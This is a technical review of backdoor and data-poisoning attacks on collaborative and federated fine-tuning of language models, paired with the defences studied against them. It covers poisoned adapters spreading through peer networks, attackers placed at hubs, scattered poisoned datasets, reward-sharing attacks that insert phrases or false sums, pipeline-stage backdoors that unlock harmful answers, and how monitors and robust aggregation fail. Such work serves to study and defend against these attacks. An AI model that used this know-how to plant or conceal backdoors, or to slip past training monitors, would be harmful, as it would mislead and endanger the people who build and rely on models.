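The delay probably occurs because ASR counts only actual refusals, and a model can move a long way towards refusing before it refuses. Suppose, for illustration, that the log-odds of refusing are 12h − 6, where h is the size of the hidden component. The model would then refuse 0.2% of triggered requests at h = 0, 5% at h = 0.25, 50% at h = 0.5 and 95% at h = 0.75. With a quarter of the backdoor in place, a test with 20 questions would produce about one refusal on average, which is easy to miss. The malicious participant's own model also needs some rounds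 to learn the backdoor thoroughly, which may add to the delay.

Other experiments support this explanation only in part. When Pan and Tang varied the size of the malicious updates, the attack's success jumped abruptly with an image classifier but rose smoothly with DistilBERT. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *CACTUS*, did see a late rise during training, using small classifiers in a decentralised network of ten participants, three of them malicious. One classifier recognised spoken words, and its trigger was a cough. With plain averaging, the share of coughs that made the classifier output "stop" was 4% after five rounds, 31% after ten, 82% after fifteen and 95% after twenty.

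The CACTUS attack uses a semantic trigger, a natural event such as a cough instead of an artificial mark, and its poisoned examples carry correct labels. The malicious participants take recordings of "stop" with and without a cough and measure how the cough shifts the classifier's internal representation. They then train the classifier to answer "stop" whenever that shift appears, whatever word is spoken. Although a cough can occur anywhere in a recording, the shared shift gives the malicious updates a common direction that persists through repeated averaging.

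Early tests are misleading because the rise comes late. A hospital that tested its model in round eight would find nothing wrong even if it knew the trigger, which it normally would not. Its adapter might already contain a substantial part of the backdoor, which it would send to its neighbours in every round. A clean result in one round is weak evidence about the model twelve rounds later, and hospitals that tested one another's early models would all be falsely reassured.

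Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed a related effect in their image classifier. After a single malicious update, success on the backdoor task first dropped and then rose again with no further attack. They suggest that the update had moved the model towards a region of weights where the backdoor works, and that honest training then happened to move it into that region.

Honest participants spread the backdoor by following the procedure. Each one averages part of it into its own adapter, trains on clean data, and sends the result to its neighbours. In the worked example, a participant two steps from the malicious one receives the hidden component only from honest neighbours. Even in a direct neighbour's average, the malicious adapter supplies only about a third of the hidden component after 24 rounds. The rest comes from that neighbour's own adapter and those of its two honest neighbours.

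This makes it hard to trace a backdoor to its source. If hospital C discovers the refusals, the adapters that caused them may have come from hospital B, which has done nothing wrong and may have no record of where its own changes came from. Expelling the malicious participant then also leaves in place every other participant whose model already carries the backdoor. A defence therefore has to work at the attacker's direct neighbours, before they merge the first adapters. CHORUS, the method Biswas and colleagues propose, attempts this.

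### The shape of the network

With a server, a participant's position makes no difference, because every update that enters the average reaches everyone in the same round. Without a server, the links between participants determine how much weight a malicious adapter gets and how far it has to travel, and having fewer links increases both. A participant with three neighbours contributes a quarter of each neighbour's average, whereas one linked to all nine others in a group of ten contributes only a tenth. But with fewer links, the backdoor takes more rounds to reach distant participants and goes through more honest training on the way.

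Feng and Stiller's results show both effects. The success rate with the cough was 15% on a ring, 44% in random networks with an average of four neighbours per participant, 55% with an average of six, and 51% when every participant was linked to every other. These figures are averages over nine ways of combining updates, most of them designed to resist malicious updates, so they understate the success rate under plain averaging.

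Enlarging the fully linked group to 50 participants, with the malicious share kept at 30%, cut the attack's success rate from 51% to 6%. Dilution cannot explain this drop, because the malicious participants still supplied the same share of the average. Feng and Stiller suggest that larger models drift apart more as the group grows, which may hinder the backdoor's spread. With a much smaller model trained on device measurements, the attack still succeeded 30% of the time with 50 participants. Very uneven data reduced the success of the cough to 11%, but accuracy on clean recordings also fell from 96% to 65%, so the classifiers were learning less well overall.

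The size of the updates also mattered. When the malicious participants kept their updates close to the size of honest ones, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time under plain averaging. A strict cap on update size might therefore stop this attack. It is less likely to stop the attack on language models, where the malicious participant trained on poisoned data and did not need to enlarge its updates.

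A malicious participant's position in the network can matter as much as the network's overall layout. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) trained small digit recognisers in networks of 50 participants with five attackers. They kept the average number of neighbours between about four and five, and changed only the pattern of links and the attackers' positions. The table gives the average success rate across honest participants after 30 rounds.

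| Pattern of links | Attackers in random positions | Most damaging positions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tight groups joined in a ring | 39% | 45% |
| Tight groups with more links between them | 41% | 46% |
| Links only between nearby participants | 32% | 50% |
| Communities with few links between them | 27% | 65% |
| A few hubs with many links | 20% | 60% |
| A well-connected core and a sparse edge | 17% | 61% |

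Networks with hubs or a core look safest when the attackers' positions are random, because most positions are at the edge, but they are among the most vulnerable when an attacker controls a central participant. The same pattern may explain why Pan and Tang's text classifier was less affected in a network with hubs than in one where every participant had the same number of neighbours. With 10% of participants malicious, the attack succeeded 39% of the time in the network with hubs and 61% of the time in the other.

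In a group of hospitals, the natural hub would be the largest one, with the most partners and data. Its central position would make it an attractive target for an intruder, and its adapter would reach the other hospitals fastest.

A defence can also look better than it is when it is tested against attackers in less influential positions. Gabrielli and Tolomei retested BALANCE, a method in which participants ignore models too different from their own, in networks of 20 participants with four attackers. When the attackers were placed as in the method's original evaluation, the backdoor succeeded 39% of the time in a random network and 16% on a ring. Moving them to more influential positions raised these rates to 99.8% and 82%. Biswas and colleagues' main experiments used a network in which every position was equivalent, so their results do not show how much more damage a well-placed attacker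 could do with language models.

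## Can it happen when every participant is honest?

A backdoor can reach the joint model even if every participant follows the agreed procedure. Suppose ten hospitals each add the same public collection of medical questions and answers to their own notes, and someone outside the project has put examples containing a trigger into that collection. All ten hospitals then unknowingly train the backdoor into their adapters, even though the outsider never sends an update.

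Zhao, Hu and Liu studied this case in February 2026. They call a participant "affected" if its data include poisoned examples, which can arrive through public datasets, crud-sourced work or records of users' conversations. The paper cites earlier estimates that planting such examples costs no more than $100. In one conversation, ChatGPT answered a question beginning with "Firstly" and added an invitation to click a link, because the researchers had instructed it to do so earlier in the conversation. ChatGPT itself had no backdoor, but the question and answer would become a poisoned example if someone collected them for training.

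Nobody in the project has misbehaved, so there is no dishonest participant to remove. Excluding an affected hospital would discard its good data along with the bad, and if all ten hospitals used the same public collection, excluding those affected would leave no participants.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Zhao, Hu and Liu fine-tuned two models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, with ten participants and a server over 100 rounds. The data came from TriviaQA and SimpleQuestions, two collections of factual questions, and all participants held data of the same kind. With 10% of the training data poisoned and the poisoned examples spread over all ten participants, the ASR was:

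| Dataset | Trigger | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | "Firstly" | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| TriviaQA | Rare letter pairs | 95.1% | 98.2% |
| SimpleQuestions | "Firstly" | 98.5% | 95.2% |
| SimpleQuestions | Rare letter pairs | 98.1% | 92.8% |

The ordinary word worked as well as the rare strings. The attack also worked with much less poisoned data. The ASR exceeded 70% when 2% of the data was poisoned, and levelled off near 95% from 6% upwards. Accuracy on clean questions fell only slightly, so a participant checking ordinary answers would have had little reason for concern.

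A second experiment varied the number of affected participants while keeping 10% of each one's data poisoned. The ASR stayed below 1% when one in ten participants was affected, but exceeded 60% when four in ten were. A single affected participant therefore has far less effect than the single malicious one in the 16-participant network.

This second experiment raises both the number of affected participants, from one to four, and the poisoned share of the combined data, from 1% to 4%. But comparing the two experiments suggests that spreading the poison matters in its own right. Poisoning 2% of every participant's data was apparently at least as effective as poisoning 10% of four participants' data, which is twice as much poison in total. This is probably because extra poisoned examples add little once a participant's model has learned to react to the trigger, so they have more effect in another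 participant's dataset, where they add a second push in the same direction.

### The number of poisoned examples or their share

Research on single trainers suggests that a project could not protect itself by adding clean data to lower these percentages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned examples largely determines whether a backdoor takes hold, and that their share of the data hardly matters.

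Their largest experiment trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, using proportionally more text for bigger models. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish when the trigger appeared, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

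Fine-tuning gave a similar picture. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the ASR. They summarised the results with a fitted curve,

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. To hold the ASR constant while n grows, 0.86^β has to shrink in proportion to 1/log n. By this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 requires only three or four more poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact form deserves little weight.

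The number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 examples for making small Llama models comply with harmful requests, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to leak the user's passwords whenever the date fell in a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750, even where these made up 49% of the data. When clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones, the behaviour usually appeared only with its trigger; otherwise, most of the backdoored agents also misbehaved on ordinary requests.

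Even a large number of poisoned documents can fail to create a reliable backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted up to 50,000 in the pretraining data of a model with 4 billion weights. After the usual later training, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

All of these experiments had a single trainer holding all the data. Whether the finding carries over to collaborative fine-tuning depends on how the participants train. If each one took a single training step per round on all its data, the weighted average of their steps would be

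Σₖ (nₖ/n)·gₖ = g,

where gₖ is participant k's step and g is the step that one trainer would take on the pooled data. Joint training would then be the same as pooled training, and the number of poisoned examples should matter in the same way. Real participants take many steps before averaging, and then it also matters whose data the examples are in.

Zhao, Hu and Liu's experiments cannot settle the question, because the number and share of poisoned examples rose together. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which poisoned the training set of a single adapter producer, likewise calls the two settings "not directly comparable". The counts also mean different things, because Souly and colleagues fine-tuned on each example once, whereas participants in a joint project train on their data again in every round. This repetition probably helps the attacker, because it keeps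 the poisoned examples in training until the last round. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned examples confined to the start of fine-tuning lost nearly all their effect after enough clean training.

### How weak signals add up

Zhao, Hu and Liu treat the backdoor as a weak signal that many participants send at once. They write an affected participant's update as

Δₖ ≈ (1 − λ)·Δₖ(task) + λ·Δₖ(backdoor) + noise,

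where λ is the contribution of the poisoned examples. The backdoor parts of different participants' updates point in much the same direction, because all the examples teach the same link between trigger and output. Averaging therefore preserves them while the noise partly cancels.

To measure the strength of this signal in a given round, the paper defines a backdoor signal-to-noise ratio:

BSNR = ‖P‖² / ‖Δ − P‖²

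Here Δ is the combined update, P is the part of it that lies along the backdoor direction, and ‖·‖ stands for length. If P has length 3 and the remainder has length 10, the ratio is 9/100, or 0.09. Nobody knows the true backdoor direction, so the researchers estimate it from the difference between two averages:

v = (mean update of affected participants − mean update of unaffected participants), scaled to length 1.

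Computing the ratio requires knowing which participants are affected. The researchers knew because they had placed the poisoned examples themselves. The people running a real project would not know, and if they did, they could tell those participants to check their data. The ratio is useful for studying how a backdoor forms, but it cannot be used to detect one in a real project.

During training the ratio rises quickly, peaks and then declines slowly. At first the model gets the poisoned examples badly wrong, so they produce large corrections that agree across affected participants. Once the model has learned the link, the poisoned examples produce only small corrections, and the affected participants' updates come to resemble everyone else's. A low ratio late in training is therefore compatible with a fully working backdoor, and a server that began inspecting updates only after the peak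 would find little evidence of it.

The peak comes earlier when more participants are affected. Its height behaves less intuitively: it grows until about half the participants are affected and then falls, although the backdoor itself keeps getting stronger. The fall comes from the way the researchers estimate the direction. As the unaffected group shrinks, its average becomes an unreliable guide to what a clean update looks like. Basic statistics gives the same answer. If individual updates vary randomly with variance σ², the difference between the averages of m affected and N − m unaffected participants has variance

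σ²·(1/m + 1/(N − m)).

With ten participants, this is 0.4σ² when five are affected, but 1.11σ² when one or nine are. The estimate is most precise when the split is even. When all ten are affected, as in the experiments with the highest attack success rates, there is no unaffected group, so the ratio cannot be calculated.

The measured curves fit the paper's account of the three phases well, but its theory is imprecise about the peak's height. If the backdoor part of the combined update grows in proportion to the number of affected participants, its square should grow faster than linearly. Yet the paper predicts and reports roughly linear growth up to one half.

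### Do existing defences fail?

The paper's abstract calls current defences "fundamentally ineffective" against scattered poison. Its own results support this only when at least half the participants are affected. Zhao, Hu and Liu tested three defences, all of which a server applies when it combines the updates:

- Krum comes from Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. The server measures how far each update lies from its nearest neighbours and keeps only the one with the smallest total squared distance.
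- FreqFed comes from Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2023), in *FreqFed*. The server converts each update into frequencies, as in sound or image compression, groups the updates by their low frequencies, and averages only the largest group.
- FoundationFL comes from Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*. The server finds the update farthest from the extremes, adds copies of it to the pool, and then takes the median of each weight or an average without the highest and lowest values.

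When fewer than half the participants were affected, Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero but lowered accuracy by 1 to 2%. With FoundationFL, the attack success rate rose. None of the three defences worked once more than half the participants were affected.

This is roughly what one would expect from the designs, since all three assume that most participants are sound. Krum's mathematical guarantee has a stricter condition, 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of bad updates and n the total, so with ten participants it covers at most three bad updates. It also assumes that sound updates vary randomly around the same value. When most participants hold poisoned data, the largest and densest group of updates is the poisoned one, and Krum and FreqFed select from it.

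FoundationFL's weakness when fewer than half of the participants are affected probably has to do with how mild the poisoned updates are. Suppose six unaffected participants propose the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for some weight, and four affected ones propose 4, 5, 6 and 7. The median of the first six is 3.5, and the median of all ten is 4.5. Only one of the four affected values lies outside the normal range, but together they shift the median. Here they shift it slightly further than they would shift a plain average. Extra copies of an update help only if the update comes from an unaffected participant.

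Krum and FreqFed may not always work when fewer than half of the participants are affected either, because all participants in these experiments had similar data. When Chen and colleagues tested FreqFed against a minority of deliberate attackers, using data that differed between participants, it gave almost no protection. Attacks meant to plant negative sentiment in Llama 2 succeeded 53 to 94% of the time with FreqFed, compared with 44 to 92% with plain averaging. They suggest that honest updates scatter when the data differ, while malicious updates resemble one another, so the largest tight group can be the malicious one even when it is a minority. The same could happen with four affected hospitals that had all downloaded the same poisoned collection, although none of these studies tested that.

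If every participant is affected to the same degree, no rule for choosing among participants can help, so the defence has to choose among training examples instead.

### Removing the examples instead of the participants

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) proposes such a defence. It appeared a month after the first paper, and all three of that paper's authors worked on it. The server cannot see anyone's data, so the participants have to screen their own. But a single participant may have too few examples to recognise a pattern, and if most of its examples on some subject are bad, it may take the bad ones for normal. *ProtegoFed* lets participants help one another without exchanging examples.

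Before training starts, each participant calculates how every one of its examples would change a small part of the adapter. Poisoned examples change the weights in similar ways because they pair different questions with the same output. Clean examples have many different answers, so their changes vary more. Converting the changes into frequencies makes the difference easier to detect. The participant groups its examples by the similarity of their changes and sends the server the average of the largest group, which does not match any actual example.

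The server then groups these averages and combines the largest group into one reference point, which it sends to every participant. Each participant adds the reference point to its own examples, sorts them again, and deletes the examples that don't end up in the same group as the reference point. A participant whose data are mostly poisoned would at first have kept the wrong group, and this second sort corrects the mistake.

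The main test had 25 participants, each with 10% of their data poisoned. On three of the four question-answering datasets, that was only 20 poisoned examples per participant. The table summarises the attack success rate (ASR) over 16 combinations of dataset and attack with Vicuna-7B. GraCeFul is an existing method for screening examples, designed for a single trainer. Here each participant ran it alone.

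| Defence | Average ASR | Combinations with an ASR above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 13 of 16 |
| Krum | 81% | 12 of 16 |
| FreqFed | 83% | 13 of 16 |
| FoundationFL | 68% | 8 of 16 |
| GraCeFul | 20% | 1 of 16 |
| ProtegoFed | 0% | 0 of 16 |

ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples, and the rest were too few to plant the backdoor. It also reduced the attack success rate to zero on eight other models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, all released before 2025. Screening took about 13 seconds per participant, roughly 1% of the training time.

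The shared reference point mattered most when the poisoned examples were unevenly distributed among participants. In a test where they outnumbered clean examples in some participants' data, screening with the reference point found nearly all of them, compared with only about half without it.

ProtegoFed also deletes some clean data. On datasets with no poison, using it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But with Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, the reported scores imply that nearly half of the deleted examples were clean. Average accuracy does not show which clean examples were deleted. If they were the unusual ones, a hospital with rare cases could lose the data it joined the project to contribute.

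ProtegoFed also assumes that the server and most participants are honest, since participants delete their own poisoned examples and nobody can check that they did. When 40% of participants deliberately sent false averages, the others still found more than 99% of their poisoned examples. But the dishonest participants could also send poisoned updates, so the researchers combined ProtegoFed with FreqFed to block those updates.

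ProtegoFed also works only if clean data form the largest group overall. It failed when most of every participant's data were poisoned. But it worked when 60% of participants had mostly poisoned data from two unrelated attackers, because the clean group, at 40%, was larger than either poisoned group. That much poison is unlikely in practice, because it would damage ordinary answers and reveal the attack.

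A more realistic worry is an attacker who knows how the screening works. The researchers built one set of poisoned examples to look more like clean data, and ProtegoFed found only 62% of them. The disguise also ruined the attack, which succeeded on less than 1% of triggered questions even with no defence. The researchers argue that attackers will generally face this trade-off between avoiding detection and keeping the attack effective, but one failed attempt is weak evidence for that.

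All four attacks in the main test taught the model to produce the same sentence, an invitation to click a link. This is the kind of uniformity ProtegoFed looks for. A backdoor like Yan and colleagues' hidden instruction to describe Joe Biden negatively has no fixed output, and the answers in its poisoned examples vary with the question. ProtegoFed might still find these examples, since they all push the model towards hostility, but the paper doesn't test such a backdoor.

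## What if participants exchange answers, hold one slice of the model, or run the server?

When participants send adapters to be averaged, a malicious participant's backdoor has to survive the averaging. An untrusted party has a different kind of control when participants exchange written answers and train on everyone's, or when they divide the model's layers and each trains only its own. In federated learning, the server that does the averaging may also be dishonest. Krum and similar rules, which choose among participants' updates, offer little protection in these three cases.

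### How answers are scored

Exchanging answers suits reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer earns a reward, typically 1 if it has the right format and the correct final result, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares each answer with the others in its group:

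Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Aᵢ is called the advantage of answer i.

Suppose a group has four answers and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one answer is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four are correct, the model learns nothing from the group because no answer is better than the rest.

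Training moves the weights in the direction

(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/|aᵢ|) · Σₜ Aᵢ · ∇ log P(token t of answer i | the question and the tokens before it),

where G is the number of answers in the group, |aᵢ| is the length of answer i in tokens (words or fragments of words), and ∇ log P is the change in the weights that makes a token more likely. The advantage depends on the answer but not on the token. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, every token in an answer gets the same value. If a correct answer contains an irrelevant sentence, training therefore reinforces that sentence as strongly as the calculation that earned the reward.

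This matters little when one organisation runs the training. The model writes all the answers itself, and it will hardly ever write a strange phrase that nobody taught it. Any harmless verbal habit it has appears in right and wrong answers alike, so the rewards and penalties for that habit roughly cancel. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, consider GRPO robust to poisoned preference data (human judgements of which answer is better) when training is centralised. Accepting answers from untrusted participants removes much of this protection.

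### Correct answers with something added

In the collaborative version, participants send one another their answers as plain text, which takes far less traffic than sending weights. Each participant then scores all the answers and trains its own model on them. A malicious participant controls only the text of its own answers, but this is enough for an attack because it can write answers that earn the full reward and also contain something unwanted.

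In the group of four, suppose that three answers come from honest participants and one from a malicious participant, whose answer is correct but opens with an irrelevant phrase:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, correct | 1 | +1 |
| Honest, wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Honest, wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Malicious, correct, with the phrase | 1 | +1 |

The phrase gets the same +1 as the correct reasoning after it. Honest correct answers also get +1, but they open in many ways, while the malicious ones all open with the same words. The phrase is also very unlikely at first, and ∇ log P is larger for unlikely tokens. Once an honest participant's model starts producing the phrase, its correct answers that contain the phrase reinforce it further, and the participant shares those answers with everyone else.

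Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this with four participants, one of them malicious. Their main models were small Qwen2.5 models from 2024 with 1.5 billion weights, one for mathematics and one for code. The malicious participant tried to teach the others four behaviours:

- inserting the phrase "All hail to the thief" at the start of the reasoning;
- calculating 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 as 5;
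- importing a code library that an attacker might own;
- writing needlessly long answers.

For the first three behaviours, ASR is the share of honest participants' answers that show the behaviour. For the fourth, the researchers measured answer length. They ran each experiment five times, for 100 rounds of exchange and training.

The phrase appeared in almost every honest participant's answers after about 40 rounds. The false sum levelled off at about 90%, partly because the models sometimes gave a different wrong answer, such as 2 + 2 = 3, which did not count as a success. The imported library reached just over 50%. Many programming problems could be solved without the library's functions, and some models called functions it did not contain. Answers more than doubled in length, so the operator of such a model would pay for more than twice as much generated text.

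The false sum could spread even though the reward is supposed to favour correct mathematics, because the reward checks only the final result. The malicious answers included the false sum midway through a solution but used the true value, 4, in later steps, so the final result was still correct. The honest models learned the false sum but did not always learn to ignore it afterwards. One model counted 2 + 2 = 5 rides, multiplied by the price of a ride, and got the wrong total. The honest participants' accuracy fell markedly on test questions that involved such sums. A reward that checked every step would catch this error, but to catch an irrelevant phrase it would have to judge every word.

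The phrase and the extra length can appear in any answer. They have no real trigger, so by the usual definition they are unwanted habits rather than backdoors. The false sum is closer to a backdoor, because it appears only when a question calls for that sum. A bad library could be the most dangerous of the four in practice, because its owner could keep it harmless during training and change it after people had started using the model's code.

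### How large a share the attacker needs

A small share of malicious answers has a disproportionate influence while the honest models are still bad at the task. Suppose a share p of a group's answers is malicious and correct, and all the honest answers are wrong. The mean reward is then p and the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so each malicious answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). Multiplying by their share gives their combined push:

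p · √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)).

The push is 0.43 when a quarter of the answers are malicious and 0.30 when a tenth are, so cutting the malicious share by more than half reduces it by less than a third.

As honest models improve, their correct answers raise the group's mean, and the malicious answers stand out less. If every answer in the group is correct, a malicious one has no advantage. Blagoev and colleagues found that most of the behaviours took longer to appear in models with 3 billion weights, which they attribute to the larger models' better answers. But the success rate still passed 50% after 20 rounds, and the attack on answer length worked better than it did on the smaller models.

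How far malicious behaviour spreads also depends on how participants divide the questions. They can all answer the same questions and pool their answers, or each can choose its own questions and submit complete groups of answers. When participants pooled answers, the inserted phrase stopped spreading at very low malicious shares, because honest answers in the same group competed with the malicious ones. When they submitted complete groups, the false sum spread almost as well at low shares as at high ones. In this setup, GRPO compares each participant's answers only with other answers from the same participant.

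Withholding the reference answers from participants did not stop the inserted phrase or the overlong answers, because a malicious participant can usually work out the right answer itself. GRPO's optional penalty for moving away from the original model gave little protection against the phrase, and it slowed learning when nobody was malicious.

### Checking the answers before training on them

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences that do better. Both examine the answers themselves, and a participant applies them before it trains.

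The first checks token probabilities. If all participants hold identical models, an honest participant can run a received answer through its own copy and check whether that model could have written it. In these experiments, the models chose each token from the 50 most likely ones, so an answer containing any token outside the top 50 must have come from another source. The check needs only one pass through the model, so it takes much less computation than generating the answer.

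The second defence uses a second model, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights, to judge each answer. The judge writes a short criticism and then accepts or rejects the answer, and a rejected answer has its reward reduced to 0. In the group of four, rejecting the malicious answer lowers its advantage from +1 to −0.58 and raises that of the honest correct answer from +1 to +1.73, so training discourages the phrase instead of ignoring it.

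| Behaviour | No defence | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | Almost 100% | Stopped | Stopped |
| False sum | About 90% | Not stopped | Spread until about round 50, then unlearned |
| Imported library | Just over 50% | Stopped | Stopped |
| Overlong answers | More than double the length | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The token check misses the false sum because "5" is a fairly likely continuation of "2 + 2 =" even for a model that usually gets it right. It misses overlong answers because the malicious participant selected them from the shared model's own output. The judge misses them too, because every step is correct and relevant. A length limit would help, but it has to suit the task, since hard questions need long answers. These models already had a limit of 1,024 tokens for the question and answer together, and their answers still more than doubled in length.

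The judge also makes expensive mistakes. The researchers gave several judges malicious answers and correct solutions from the mathematics dataset itself. The table shows the share that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Answers with the false sum | Answers with the phrase | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights, criticism first | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion weights, verdict only | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
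| 7 billion weights, criticism first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion weights, criticism first | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The judge used in the main experiments rejected about a quarter of the honest solutions. Each rejection gives a correct answer the same reward as a wrong one, so training may push the model away from good reasoning. The largest judge accepted nearly all the honest solutions, but it also accepted more than a third of the answers with the phrase, so using a larger judge would not have solved the problem. When it accepted those answers, its criticism often did not mention the phrase. The researchers suspect that larger models concentrate on the mathematics and overlook irrelevant additions.

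Using the trained model as its own judge failed completely. Early in training it rarely gave a clear verdict, and later it accepted everything. The reward depended on the final result of an answer, not on whether the model was right to accept it, so the reward didn't train the model to reject anything.

The token check has a different weakness because it needs identical models. Participants with different models would each have to keep a copy of everyone else's. If participants with identical models published their random seeds, and their machines gave exactly reproducible results, anyone could in principle regenerate an answer and reject it if a single token differed. Blagoev and colleagues did not build this stricter check. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes related checks in a public training run, where trusted machines recompute part of each worker's calculation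 and a seed determines which questions the worker must answer.

None of the four attacks was designed to evade these defences. A judge reads text written by the party it is judging, and that party could add something to influence the verdict. The good results against the phrase and the library are therefore stronger evidence of protection against careless attackers than against determined ones.

### Holding one slice of the model

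Pipeline splitting divides the model itself. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each participant holds a consecutive block of them, called a stage. With four stages, a request x passes through

h₁ = f₁(x), h₂ = f₂(h₁), h₃ = f₃(h₂), output = f₄(h₃),

where each f is one participant's stage and each h is a long list of numbers that the participant sends to the next. During training, correction signals travel back in the opposite direction and tell each participant how to adjust its own layers. This lets people with ordinary machines train a model that would not fit on any one of them.

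The participant in the second stage receives h₁ and sends h₂. It sees neither the request nor the answer as text, and it cannot add poisoned examples to the training data. It does control a quarter of the layers, however, and in a single pipeline no averaging dilutes its changes. (Larger systems run several copies of each stage and average them, which brings some dilution back.)

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that holding one slice of the model is enough to plant a backdoor. They split Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small model from 2024, into four equal stages and gave the attacker the second. The participants were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance. The attacker wanted the model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger word and to keep refusing the rest.

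The original model was public, so before the joint training the attacker trained a private copy of all of it, changing only the layers it would later hold. This gave it a set of weight changes that produced the backdoor. During the joint training, it gradually added those changes to its stage while doing its share of the honest work. This works because small changes to a model's weights roughly add up. Fine-tuning on finance changes the model in ways that have little to do with the trigger, so it leaves most of the backdoor intact.

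The attacker does not need to read the request, because the numbers in h₁ still encode the presence of the trigger word. The later stages depend on these numbers for any information about the request's wording. The altered layers learn to react to the encoded trigger, and the two honest stages after them turn the result into text.

Adding the trigger word to harmful requests cut the share of safe answers from 80% to 6%, as judged by a separate safety model. The model also answered about a fifth of harmful requests after fine-tuning with no attacker, which explains the 80% starting figure. The trigger made a much bigger difference here than in the federated experiments of Chen and colleagues, where attacks on Llama 2 unlocked harmful answers almost as often without it. One likely reason is that the attacker's private training here paired harmful requests with refusals whenever the trigger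 was missing.

The validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts finance conversations it has not trained on, barely changed. An earlier attack on pipeline training had corrupted the signals between stages, which a drop in performance would reveal. In this attack, the participants would have seen a normal training run, because none of their finance conversations contained the trigger. Part of the backdoor also survived later safety training.

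The experiment covers one small model and one dataset, and it trained the full weights of each stage rather than adapters. It also assumes that the attacker knows in advance which layers it will hold. Assigning stages at random and at the last moment would make the attack more work but would not rule it out, because the attacker could prepare changes for every possible stage.

### Watching the signals between stages

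Ersoy and colleagues tested no defence during the joint training. The nearest existing one comes from Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, who place trusted machines between the stages. These verifiers keep a running average of the signals that pass through:

mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·(average signal from the stage's workers at step t),

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. When a worker's signal is unusually far from the average, the verifier replaces it and records a violation. Repeated violations lead to a ban.

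The method works well against sabotage. In a test with 128 workers training a model with 0.6 billion weights, three of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks. The verifiers caught 92% of the malicious workers, and 84% of the workers they banned were malicious. The final loss was 3.831, almost the same as the 3.821 in a run without attackers.

*SENTINEL* missed some attacks, such as one that flipped the sign of 1% of the values in the backward signals. That attack raised the loss only to 3.99, and Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too weak to detect are also too weak to do much damage to training. This argument applies to sabotage but not to backdoors, because an attacker who plants a backdoor wants ordinary performance to stay the same. *SENTINEL* lists backdoors among the threats that remain open. A merged backdoor might still shift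 the ordinary signals enough for a verifier to notice, but neither study tested this.

The verifiers also require all workers to be honest during an initial period of training, honest workers to run the first and last stages throughout, and most workers at every stage to be honest. Ersoy and colleagues' pipeline did not meet the last condition, because it had one worker per stage and the one at the second stage was dishonest.

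A more thorough option is to have a second worker repeat every calculation. According to Dolatabadi and colleagues, this catches all the sabotage they studied but halves training speed, from 12,966 tokens per second to 6,483 in their comparison. Duplication should also expose a backdoor if the second worker keeps its own honest copy of the stage, because altered weights would give different results. The slowdown is a serious drawback for volunteers who joined forces because they were short of computing power.

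### A dishonest server

In federated learning, a dishonest server can change the final model after the last round, when no further updates from honest participants will dilute the change. Zhu and colleagues asked whether such a server could plant advertisements in the model without seeing the participants' data or making the model worse at its task.

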